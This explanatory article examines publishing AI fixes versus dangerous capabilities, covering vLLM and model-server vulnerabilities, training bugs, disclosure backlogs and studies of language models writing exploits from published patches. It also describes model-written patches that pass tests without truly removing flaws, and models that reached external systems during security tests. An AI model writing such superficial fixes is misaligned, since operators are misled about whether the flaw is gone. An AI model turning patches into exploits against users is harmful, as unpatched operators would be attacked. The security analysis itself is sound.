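# Publishing fixes and efficiency gains for AI systems, and how that differs from publishing dangerous capabilities

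## The three kinds of information and the question they raise

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers and researchers publish much of their work as papers, code and trained models that anyone can download. Some of these publications fix faults in AI systems, and others make the systems cheaper to run or help them use less electricity. A small number explain how to make a model do something that could cause severe harm. Researchers have argued for years about how freely to share each kind, and arguments that hold for one kind often fail for another.

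A *patch* is a change to software or to a model that removes a fault. Many patches remove a *vulnerability*, a fault that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner does not want. A recent example comes from vLLM, a free program that runs language models on a server and sends their answers to users. According to the United States government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions of vLLM from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 responded to an invalid image with an error message that revealed an address in the server's memory. Combined with a second fault, in a library that decodes images and video, this leak could let an outsider run commands on the server. The NVD published its entry on 2 February 2026. Operators could protect themselves from the attack by installing the new version, without understanding how the attack worked.

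An *efficiency improvement* is a method that gives the same AI performance for less computation, money or energy. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents one for attention, the step in which a language model compares every piece of a text with every other piece. A text of N pieces produces a table of N × N scores, so a text twice as long needs a table four times as large. Standard programs write this table to the graphics chip's main memory and then read it back, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for these transfers. FlashAttention instead splits the calculation into blocks that fit into the much smaller and faster memory next to the chip's processors.

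The difficulty with blocks is an operation called softmax, which turns a row of scores into proportions that add up to one and so seems to need the whole row at once. The FlashAttention program gets round this by keeping two running figures for each row: the largest score so far, *m*, and a sum of exponentials, *ℓ*. When a new block arrives, the program rescales the old sum and adds the new one:

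ℓ(new) = e^(m(old) − m(new)) × ℓ(old) + e^(m(block) − m(new)) × ℓ(block)

The method computes attention exactly. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, for the attention step of a mid-sized version of the language model GPT-2, it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, because the program recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them. Recalculating is still faster because the chip does arithmetic quickly but moves data slowly.

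A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Information that unlocks one may be a recipe, meaning a set of training examples and settings that gives an ordinary model the harmful skill. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Urbina and co-workers showing that people could repurpose standard AI tools from the pharmaceutical industry to help design chemical weapons. Those tools were narrow, so a model need not be large or general-purpose to carry this sort of risk.

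### The parts of an AI system

Each of the publications above could concern any of several parts of an AI system. The central part is the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. There is also the code that produced the weights, the software that runs them and the safeguards that limit what users can get from them. Who has to act before a fix or efficiency gain takes effect depends on which part it changes.

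| Part | What it does | How a fix spreads | How a saving spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Defines the model's structure and adjusts the weights during training | Developers adopt the corrected code, but models from earlier runs keep their faults until someone retrains them | The next training run costs less for anyone who has the data and the chips |
| Weights | Determine how the model turns an input into an output | A company that hosts the model can swap the weights for all its users at once, while people who downloaded the old ones must replace them themselves | Everyone who downloads a smaller set of weights can run it on a cheaper machine |
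| Serving software | Loads the weights, takes requests and returns answers | Each operator installs a new version | The new version brings the saving, and the model stays the same |
| Safeguards | Refuse or block harmful requests, through training or through separate filters | A hosting company applies the fix centrally, while someone with a private copy of the model can leave it out | Whoever runs the filter pays less for each request it checks |

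Weights do nothing by themselves, but Seger and colleagues explain that anyone who also has the code specifying the model's structure can run the model or train it further with very little computing power. Withholding the serving software is no real barrier, because an outsider can write a substitute. A model therefore counts as *open-weight* if anyone can download its weights, whatever else its developer holds back. Safeguards outside the weights are even weaker once the model is on someone else's machine. For example, a user of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code.

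Other companies also ship serving software inside their own products, which adds a step between a patch and the people who need it. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 25.11*, a ready-made package for NVIDIA's chips, contains vLLM 0.11.0, which by its version number falls within the range that the February patch repaired. The later package, NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.02*, contains version 0.15.1, which came after the repair. Anyone still running the older package has the fault unless somebody repaired that copy separately. Red Hat, which sells its own packaged versions, was still adding notices of corrected packages to the NVD's entry on 29 June 2026, almost five months after the database first published it.

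One part of a system can also be used to attack a different part. In June 2026 another database entry, NVD's *CVE 2026 41523* (2026), described a weakness in versions of the serving software vLLM before 0.22.0. An attacker could exploit it by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Patching vLLM therefore protected its operators against malicious models released by others.

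### Why published knowledge is a public good

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and it is hard to keep anybody from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* notes that the definition has little to do with whether a government or a private firm provides the good. Knowledge fits this definition well. An essay from Columbia Business School on intellectual property puts the cost of one more person using a piece of knowledge at zero. The National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003) traces this observation to Augustine, around the year 400, and to a letter on patents that Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1813.

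In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) describes software and knowledge about algorithms as non-rival goods, which more people could use at low cost if developers made them freely available. For example, two laboratories can both use the FlashAttention algorithm on their own chips without slowing each other down, but they cannot both have the whole of one graphics chip at the same time.

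Copying a faster attention program costs almost nothing, but a laboratory needs suitable chips and engineers to benefit from it, and Bostrom notes that implementing another group's idea takes time and effort. He also raises an older worry from economics, that a firm has less reason to pay for research if it cannot keep the value of its ideas to itself. Some incentives remain when research is published openly, however, including talented researchers' wish to build a reputation by publishing.

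People still share efficiency gains in AI software and build on one another's work. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, rewrote the method for NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. They measured it running up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version written in Triton, a common programming language for such chips. They released the code under a permissive licence and began adding it to popular libraries to benefit as many people as possible. Another group then released a variant that works with 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit ones. *FLAMIA* (2026), a project of Yandex's research group, bases its own public 4-bit program on that variant and adds further optimisations. Serving software also grows through shared work. For example, vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* combines 584 changes from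 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project.

The properties that let knowledge spread easily also make publication hard to undo. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car because it made a fixed number of them, and each is in one place. A file can be copied without limit, every copy works as well as the original, and the author does not know who has one. For example, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved individually. Seger and colleagues recount that within about a week, someone had leaked the weights to the public internet. The files for a large model usually total less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

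Permanence is good when a published method is useful, because nobody can later take the saving away from the people who rely on it, but it is a serious problem when the information is harmful. Seger and colleagues stress that an open release cannot be undone, and that a developer who later issues a patch cannot make anyone install it. People who want to misuse a model have a reason to keep the unpatched copy. So a developer can hold something back today and still publish it next year, but cannot withdraw it after publishing.

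### How the categories overlap

The three kinds of information are harder to tell apart in an actual release than in a definition. A patch reveals the fault it removes. The NVD's entry for vLLM names the affected versions and describes the weakness in the same paragraph as the repair. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how the two faults combine and links to the repaired code. Operators need some of this detail to judge whether their servers are at risk, but an attacker can use the same detail to learn where to look on any server whose operator has not yet installed the new version.

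A fault can become public before a patch exists. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes a flaw in LMCache, an add-on that stores a model's intermediate results so the model doesn't have to repeat work. An outsider could run code on an LMCache server that was reachable over a network, and no fix existed at the time of the report. Operators who installed this efficiency tool to save computation also took on the vulnerability. Sometimes researchers publish an unrepaired fault on purpose, after giving the maker time to act. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that the security firm Striga published two faults in the Windows updater of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, after 90 days passed without a patch. Such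 publications warn operators, who can at least restrict access to the software, but don't give them a way to repair the fault. In that respect they are closer to information about dangerous capabilities than to a fix.

Corrections can also make a model more capable. If a mistake in the training code adjusts the weights badly, every model trained with that code performs worse than it should. Publishing the correction improves all later models trained with that code, including at harmful tasks. Seger and colleagues observe that publishing the best training settings for an open-weight model would likewise make the model more capable and possibly more dangerous. They also note that good settings let people train a better model with the same amount of computing, so such settings are also an efficiency improvement.

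Efficiency gains can also give models new capabilities. Dao and colleagues measured faster training, but they also claimed "entirely new capabilities" for models that could now take in longer texts. With FlashAttention, a model became the first of its type to do better than chance on Path-X, a test that requires it to handle sequences of 16,000 elements; it scored 61.4 per cent. Sequences of that length had been impractical for earlier models because of the memory and time they needed. The program works equally well for a hospital and a criminal group, because the faster attention calculation doesn't depend on what the text is about.

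A single release can also contain both a fix and an efficiency gain. NVIDIA's 26.02 package includes the repaired vLLM and a version of FlashAttention, so an operator who downloads it for the security fix also gets the faster attention program. A rule that treated fixes and efficiency gains differently would have to split releases like this one.

### The main positions

Some researchers want to publish by default, because open knowledge benefits many people and helps those who work on defences. Others would publish fixes but judge capabilities research case by case. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) takes a similar view, offering a framework for such judgements and warning that the lessons of software security may not carry over to AI. The most restrictive position is to hold back some efficiency research too, since whatever makes a powerful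 model cheaper also makes it cheaper for attackers.

Bostrom's analysis partly supports more than one of these camps. He expects the short-term effects of openness to be mostly beneficial, except for plainly harmful applications such as code for autonomous weapons, and he notes that basic AI research is rarely tied to one application. Over the longer term, he worries that openness about code and science could tighten the race between developers so much that a developer that paused for safety would lose. He does not conclude that anyone should restrict work on efficiency.

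The question to ask of any publication about AI is who gains which new abilities from it. Labels such as "fix" or "saving" do not settle the disagreement, because a single release can deserve several of them. After the vLLM patch, operators could close a hole in their servers, but attackers who had never noticed the hole could start searching for servers that still had it. After FlashAttention, anyone with a suitable chip could process longer texts on the same budget. A published recipe for a harmful skill might give that skill to someone who could never have worked it out alone, and there might be no fix for everyone else to install.

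## How a published fix protects the users of AI systems

A patch protects only the users who install it, and work can stall at any stage before that. First, someone notices a fault and reports it to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers check that the fault is real, write a repair and release a new version. Users then install it, often after testing that it breaks nothing they depend on.

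Publishing a description of a fault lets other people reproduce it and narrow down the cause. Once the fix is public too, outsiders can check it and look for the same mistake in their own code, and users can see from the release notice which versions are unsafe. Attackers read the same notices, so people who find a vulnerability usually tell the maintainers first and the public later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Developers can discuss a fault openly from the start if attackers can't exploit it.

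### An error in training software

In October 2024, developers published a fix for an error in gradient accumulation, a way of training models on chips with little memory. At each step of training, a program gives the model a batch of texts, measures how badly it predicts them (the *loss*) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Because a large batch needs a lot of memory, gradient accumulation divides it into small batches, works through them one at a time and adds up the adjustments before applying them. The result should match training on the whole batch at once.

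In practice it did not match, because the software averaged wrongly. Suppose there are G small batches, and small batch number i has a total loss Lᵢ over mᵢ tokens, the pieces of text that the model has to predict. The correct calculation divides the whole loss by the whole number of tokens. The faulty code worked out an average for each small batch and then took the average of those averages:

correct loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_G) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)

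faulty loss = (1/G) × (L₁/m₁ + L₂/m₂ + … + L_G/m_G)

For example, suppose one small batch has 10 tokens and a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens and a total loss of 90. The correct loss is 110/100, or 1.1. The faulty formula averages the two batches' mean losses per token, 2 and 1, and gives 1.5, because it counts each token in the short batch nine times as much as each token in the long one. The two formulas agree when all the small batches have the same number of tokens, which may help explain why the error lasted so long.

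According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by Unsloth, which makes a training library, one person noticed the discrepancy in 2021 and another, Benjamin Marie, rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth reproduced it by training on 16 texts per update, split in different ways. The loss was higher when the texts were split into more pieces. Some people blamed rounding errors. To test this, the team removed the division from the formula, and the loss curves for all the splits then matched, so the mistake had to be in the number the formula divided by.

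Unsloth also checked whether the error affected the trained weights or only the reported loss. It compared weights trained with gradient accumulation to weights trained on full batches, and the distance between them grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps rose. It claims that the corrected code reduces this error more than tenfold. Unsloth's post does not measure how much worse the affected models answered questions, so the practical damage is uncertain.

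Unsloth published its report on 15 October. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced a fix for Transformers, a widely used library for training and running models. The Hugging Face team had written the fix in under 24 hours. It covered only the most popular models, and Hugging Face planned to ask volunteers to extend it to the others before the next release. In the meantime, users could install the development version. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) summarised Unsloth's report as showing that most training frameworks had critical problems of this kind.

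The 2021 discovery had evidently not led to a widespread fix. In 2024 other developers had a test that anyone could repeat and working code to copy, and the fix reached a major library within days. Like any fix to training code, it did not change models that people had already trained.

### A vulnerability copied between model servers

Developers of serving software also copy from one another, and sometimes they copy a vulnerability. In 2024 researchers at the security software company Oligo Security found a vulnerability in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models. Llama Stack received messages over a network and unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool for storing and restoring data. Pickle can run commands hidden in the data. Llama Stack did not check who had sent a message, so an outsider who could reach the right network port could run commands on the server. Meta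 fixed this in October 2024 by switching to JSON, a text format.

The researchers then searched other serving programs and found nearly identical code in several of them, in some cases because developers had copied whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a rival to vLLM, began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". The Hacker News (2025) reported the pattern in November, and CybersecAsia listed which versions had been fixed. The table combines their accounts with Oligo's.

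| Program | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | JSON instead of pickle, from version 0.0.41 | October 2024 |
| vLLM | A newer engine without the fault became the default, while the older engine stays vulnerable | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | A check that messages carry a valid authentication code, from version 0.18.2 | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | A different data format instead of pickle | June 2025 |
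| SGLang | Incomplete when Oligo reported | None |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research program | No repair when Oligo reported | None |

Meta's patch was public for about seven months before vLLM's developers dealt with the same weakness. Anyone could have compared the two programs in that time, but a public patch protects copied code only if somebody looks for the copies. Oligo's staff did, which led to repairs in three more projects. The company also found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working model servers. It did not establish how many of those servers had the fault.

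Operators could learn more from the published details than from a bare instruction to update. For instance, someone who had installed the new vLLM but still used the older engine could see that the update alone was not enough. Users of SGLang and Sarathi-Serve were worse off because they learned of a danger without getting a complete fix. Oligo Security points out that some known faults never receive a CVE number, the public identifier that databases use to list a vulnerability. Tools that look up CVE numbers will not warn anyone about these faults.

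### Repairing hosted and downloaded models

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users don't have to install anything to get a fix. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a repair in unusual detail. In August and early September 2025, three faults made the company's Claude models give worse answers. The faults were in the software and settings around the models, so the company did not have to retrain them.

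From 5 August, one fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers the company had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the figure reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had far more trouble than others.

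On 25 August a wrong setting on some servers caused another fault that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault took longer to understand. To choose the next token, Claude's software first looks for the most probable candidates. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable one because different steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates. The errors came and went depending on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers replaced the approximate method with an exact one and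 accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's tests had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. User reports therefore mattered a lot, but users could only describe symptoms, which differed between platforms. Outsiders cannot inspect a hosted model's servers the way Unsloth could inspect and rerun open training code.

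Even a central repair took time to reach everyone. Engineers began deploying the corrected routing on 4 September, but it did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud service until 16 September, and Amazon's until 18 September. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, announced on 12 September that the causes were known and that countermeasures were in place. The full account followed on 17 September. By then most users no longer needed protection from the faults, but they could see which models and dates were suspect and recheck their work from that period. Anthropic had also sent the engineers behind the approximate method a short program that reproduced its fault, and correcting the method could help others who use the same compiler.

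If a fault is in the weights, a hosting company can still replace them for all its users, but anyone who downloaded a copy has to replace their own. Some will have trained their copy further on their own data and would have to repeat that training on the corrected weights.

The weights are also harder to correct than code. A maintainer can often find the lines of a program that cause a fault, as Hugging Face's team did with the wrong average, but no such line causes a model's harmful answer. The developer has to train the model on more examples, which changes weights that also affect its other answers. The model may then refuse a dangerous question in one wording and still answer it in another, or it may start refusing harmless questions. Developers therefore have to test much more than the reported behaviour, and a successful test of one wording is weaker evidence of a repair than a corrected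 line of code.

### The repair backlog

Since the spring of 2026, AI models have found possible vulnerabilities much faster than people can deal with them. Most of the public figures concern ordinary open-source programs such as web servers and office software, but a fault in a model server goes through the same stages. Anthropic searches such programs with its Claude models and keeps a public tally. Coopersmith (2026) copied the first figures to a security mailing list on 23 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later column comes from Anthropic (2026), and the last two rows of percentages and differences are calculated from the others.

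| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Findings patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that had been patched doubled, while the number still unpatched roughly tripled. Over those 164 days, total reports grew by about 21 a day and total patches by about 3 a day. These are net figures, since the company sometimes removes entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported findings fell from October to November because many had turned out to be duplicates.

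Not every report describes a real vulnerability, either. Claude had produced 37,966 candidates by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent. However, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63 per cent) went to maintainers without such a review, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false alarms. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes the 1,596 spring reports as verified before maintainers saw them, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. The true share of real faults with a patch may be higher than 12 per cent, both because some reports may be false alarms and because some maintainers ship repairs without announcing them.

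Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the tally with the company's own detailed list about five months after the project began. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The dashboard then showed 421 findings as patched, but he could find only 202 marked as fixed in the list. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. That difference wastes maintainers' time, because they use severity ratings to decide what to repair first. Garrity also found 18 faults that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

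Outsiders can check only part of this record because coordinated disclosure keeps the details private for a time. In June, the Atlantic Council found that 27 of the 1,611 entries had public details. It suggested that companies could publish combined figures earlier, such as the types of fault and how quickly maintainers reply, without exposing any particular program to attack.

Maintainers generally respond quickly. An analysis by the security company Tuskira, reported by Help Net Security, found that maintainers took a median of about five hours to acknowledge a report. Repairs take longer, and many projects have few people to make them. The team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine that the reports and enquiries in its security inbox had risen from around nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, complained in May that researchers with the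 same AI tools were all reporting the same faults to his project's private security list. Public reports would reduce this duplication, because researchers could see which faults had already been found, but they would also show attackers faults that had not been repaired.

Several groups are trying to increase the capacity to repair faults. In March 2026, seven technology companies made $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort and repair them, according to the Atlantic Council. In June, the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, which is meant to give projects a shared response team and a standard way to coordinate disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine reports that at least four other such efforts began within about two months.

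A patch from the maintainer still has to reach the machines that need it. A flaw in ImageMagick, an image-editing program, can carry over into eighteen or more packages that other people build from it, and each needs its own update. Businesses then test the new version, because a stricter input check, for example, may reject files that used to work. Help Net Security puts this testing at two to six weeks for ordinary packages, and Tuskira estimates that the whole process, from private report to installed fix, takes three to five months. That estimate comes from adding up typical delays rather than tracking individual patches.

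Publishing the settings a fault depends on can make this last stage easier. Tuskira's analysts imagine a company with 1,200 copies of the web server nginx and a critical flaw in one of its modules. Only some copies include the module, fewer have the vulnerable settings, and fewer still are open to the internet, so three copies need emergency work and the rest can wait for a normal update. An operator who knew only that nginx had a critical flaw would have to treat all 1,200 as urgent.

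### Patches written by AI models

One response to the backlog is to have AI models write repairs as well as find faults. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one attempt, in which the security firm's engineers worked with OpenAI's models and the maintainers of open-source projects. In the first week they submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, and 51 reports of problems across 19 projects. A good pull request leaves a maintainer with less to do than a description of the fault alone, but a bad one adds work because somebody has to find out what is wrong with it.

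1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an experiment on how good such patches are. The company's researchers chose six vulnerabilities, in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging program ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The maintainers' fix for each one changed several parts of the code. The researchers picked recent vulnerabilities so that these fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

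In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in three arrangements: a single try, repeated tries with a checking program, and free exploration. For each arrangement they wrote nine sets of instructions, some with correct guidance about the fault and some with wrong guidance, and ran each combination 20 times. This gave 540 patches per vulnerability and model, or 6,480 in all. They removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the maintainers' real patch. Both models then graded every patch, and people reviewed the disagreements.

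| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0 per cent |
| Removed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1 per cent |
| Left it in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9 per cent |

The researchers had expected more than 67 per cent of the patches to fall into the first group. The share was 31 per cent when all the information was correct and 15 per cent when some of it was wrong about the cause or the repair. A clear and accurate public description of a fault so seems to help a model repair it, although even 31 per cent is low.

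More than a third of the patches that did remove the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, for instance, the program passed text from users to a component that could run it as code. A proper repair would replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often just blocked certain characters in the text. Blocking them stops the attack in the test, and an operator who installs such a patch may think the problem is gone, but another attacker might find a way round it.

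The study has drawn strong criticism. In *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer objects that the study gives no human figure to compare with the 26 per cent. He adds that in the two cases where the study lets readers check human repairs, the first repair was also defective. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists arithmetic errors in the study and earlier research it ignores, and cites a post in which Trail of Bits calls the benchmark misleading. Trail of Bits has an interest in the matter because the study criticises two patches from the company's project with OpenAI.

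The objection about human performance is fair and limits what anyone can conclude about whether models should write patches. The test used difficult vulnerabilities, so the success rate for simple ones could be much higher. 1Password also acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. But the finding that many patches look right but fail doesn't depend on a comparison with people. At two to three dollars per attempt, a model can produce candidate patches far faster than maintainers can check them, and checking was already the slow part.

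### Reporting faults in models

So far the faults have mostly been in programs, where people who find them at least have an established way to report them. Software has CVE numbers and organisations such as the CERT Coordination Center that pass a report to every affected company. Much less of this exists for faults in models. A typical fault might be a form of words that gets past a model's safeguards, and the same words may work on models from several companies. The person who finds it often has to work out whom to tell and then fill in a separate form for each company.

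*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a research organisation. Some systems accepted only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents that had already happened. Google divided attacks through a model's instructions into four types, and its vulnerability programme accepted reports of three. Most forms identified the model only by name, although a developer may also need to know its version, its mode and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.

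They also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. With the copied server code, people could search public programs for the same mistake. But if a company keeps a report about its model private, other developers may not learn that their own models have the same weakness unless the reporter tells them.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that prepares one report for many recipients. It first asks whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and stops, because even sending evidence of it can be a crime. Other reporters fill in as few as six required fields and can add more detail. The system then turns the answers into a file that other organisations'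 software can read, and suggests where to send it. Reporters can choose among dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, or keep the file and send it themselves.

Longpre and colleagues improved the design with feedback from 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tried early versions with researchers who had found real faults. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also recognise that a collection of unrepaired faults would attract attackers, which is one reason the system doesn't store reports by default. FLARE-AI covers only the reporting stage, so each developer still has to find a repair and get it to the model's users.

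Developers can also help one another by publishing accounts of their own failures. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed incidents in which models reached external systems during security tests, in some cases because staff had set up the tests incorrectly. Other laboratories could use these accounts to check their own tests for the same mistake, though it is unclear whether any has found one this way. Competition discourages such disclosures, because a company that describes its failure embarrasses itself and helps its rivals.

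## How attackers use a published fix, and how its release is timed

Attackers can read a public fix as soon as operators can. They compare the repaired program with the previous version, a technique security specialists call patch diffing. Suppose the new version of a server checks that an incoming message isn't too long, and the old version didn't. The added check shows which part of the old program had the fault and what kind of input triggers it.

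If the maker publishes source code, an attacker can read the changed lines. Makers of closed programs such as Windows release only compiled files, which lack most of the names and comments that make code readable, but a specialist can still find the change by comparing the old and new files. The attacker then has to write an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the fault.

Attackers used to take a while to turn a published fix into an exploit. In the Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities that were already public. Operators relied on that delay to protect them during the *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming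 public and its installation on a given system.

### The race between installation and attack

A simple model shows how much the delay is worth. Let N be the number of devices, a(t) the share that have installed the patch t days after its release, and T the day on which an exploit is ready. Then:

exposure = N × ∫ (1 − a(t)) dt, from t = T onward

The term 1 − a(t) is the share of devices still unpatched. The result is in device-days, so ten unpatched devices add ten device-days for each day an exploit exists.

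This example uses 1,000 devices and a schedule based on Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers. According to Xiao and colleagues, a patch typically reaches 90 per cent of enrolled devices in seven days, and the service forces a restart on day 11. For simplicity, the example assumes that installation is even during the first week, so the share of devices patched by day t is a(t) = 0.9t/7. The share then stays at 0.9 until day 11, when the remaining devices install the patch.

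If the exploit is ready on day 14, every device already has the patch and the exposure is zero. If it is ready after 18 hours, or 0.75 days, the integral from then to day 7 is 3.14 days. The last tenth of the devices wait four more days, which adds 0.4 days. Multiplying the total by 1,000 gives about 3,540 device-days.

| Exploit ready | Devices still unpatched at that time | Exposure in device-days |
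|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000 | 4,250 |
| After 18 hours | 904 | 3,540 |
| After 3 days | 614 | 1,830 |
| After 7 days | 100 | 400 |
| After 14 days | 0 | 0 |

Installing a fix faster reduces exposure more than proportionally. If the same company did everything in half the time, reaching 90 per cent of devices after three and a half days and the rest after five and a half, an exploit ready after 18 hours would cause about 1,450 device-days of exposure, 59 per cent less than at its original pace.

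Exposure is worst when attackers can read a fix before anyone can install it. Open-source projects often add a repair to their public code before they include it in a release. If the release comes 18 days after the repair and an exploit takes one hour, all 1,000 devices are exposed for almost 18 days. The installation period adds 4,250 device-days, for a total of about 22,000.

A device that never receives the patch adds one device-day every day, so the total keeps growing. This applies to old programs that nobody supports and to downloaded copies of AI models whose owners ignore a correction.

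Device-days measure opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. The model counts a public web server and a computer deep inside a company network equally, although attackers can reach the server much more easily.

### How fast AI models can write exploits

Xiao and colleagues tested how much language models shorten T. In the first part of the study, they used 18 security patches for the component of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. They gave each model the changed source code, the component's name, a severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the patch. The models had no internet access, and the researchers withheld the security notice and the original finder's demonstration of the fault.

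Each of six models got three tries per patch. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered the fault in 14 of the 18 cases and produced a working exploit in eight. An exploit counted as working only if it read a secret file through the old version and failed against the repaired one. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released the version containing the fix used for that first exploit 18 days after adding the fix to the public code.

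Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the faults but made only two exploits, and Opus 4.5 triggered only two faults. When the researchers gave the three best models 50 tries per patch, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the faults on every try, while the other two each did so for one fault.

The second part used 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. The models worked from compiled files and Microsoft's short public notices, without source code. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system in 18 cases, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It was also the only model to build full exploits, which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It built eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

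Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these, and turned one rated "unlikely" into a full exploit. Operators who use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may therefore be installing them too late. Xiao and colleagues suggest the ratings reflect what human researchers can do.

These results have several limits. Anthropic tested its own models and has an interest in showing that they are powerful. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript component on its own, and an attacker would face further protections in the full browser. To use any of the Windows faults, an attacker would already have to be able to run programs on the machine. The researchers built the test environment beforehand, and the quoted prices cover only the models' fees.

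Writing an exploit is also just one step of an attack. The attacker has to find suitable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But exploit writing was the step that most needed scarce experts, so making it easier lets more people attempt the rest.

### Attacks after real disclosures

Reports of real attacks are consistent with these laboratory results. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in the programming notebook Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. The attackers may have worked from the written descriptions instead of the patches, so these cases don't isolate the effect of publishing a fix.

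The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a more direct test. The security analyst Himanshu Anand downloaded the changes from several patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites, and built a working exploit in half an hour with a language model's help. Anand has more than ten years of experience, so a beginner might have needed much longer.

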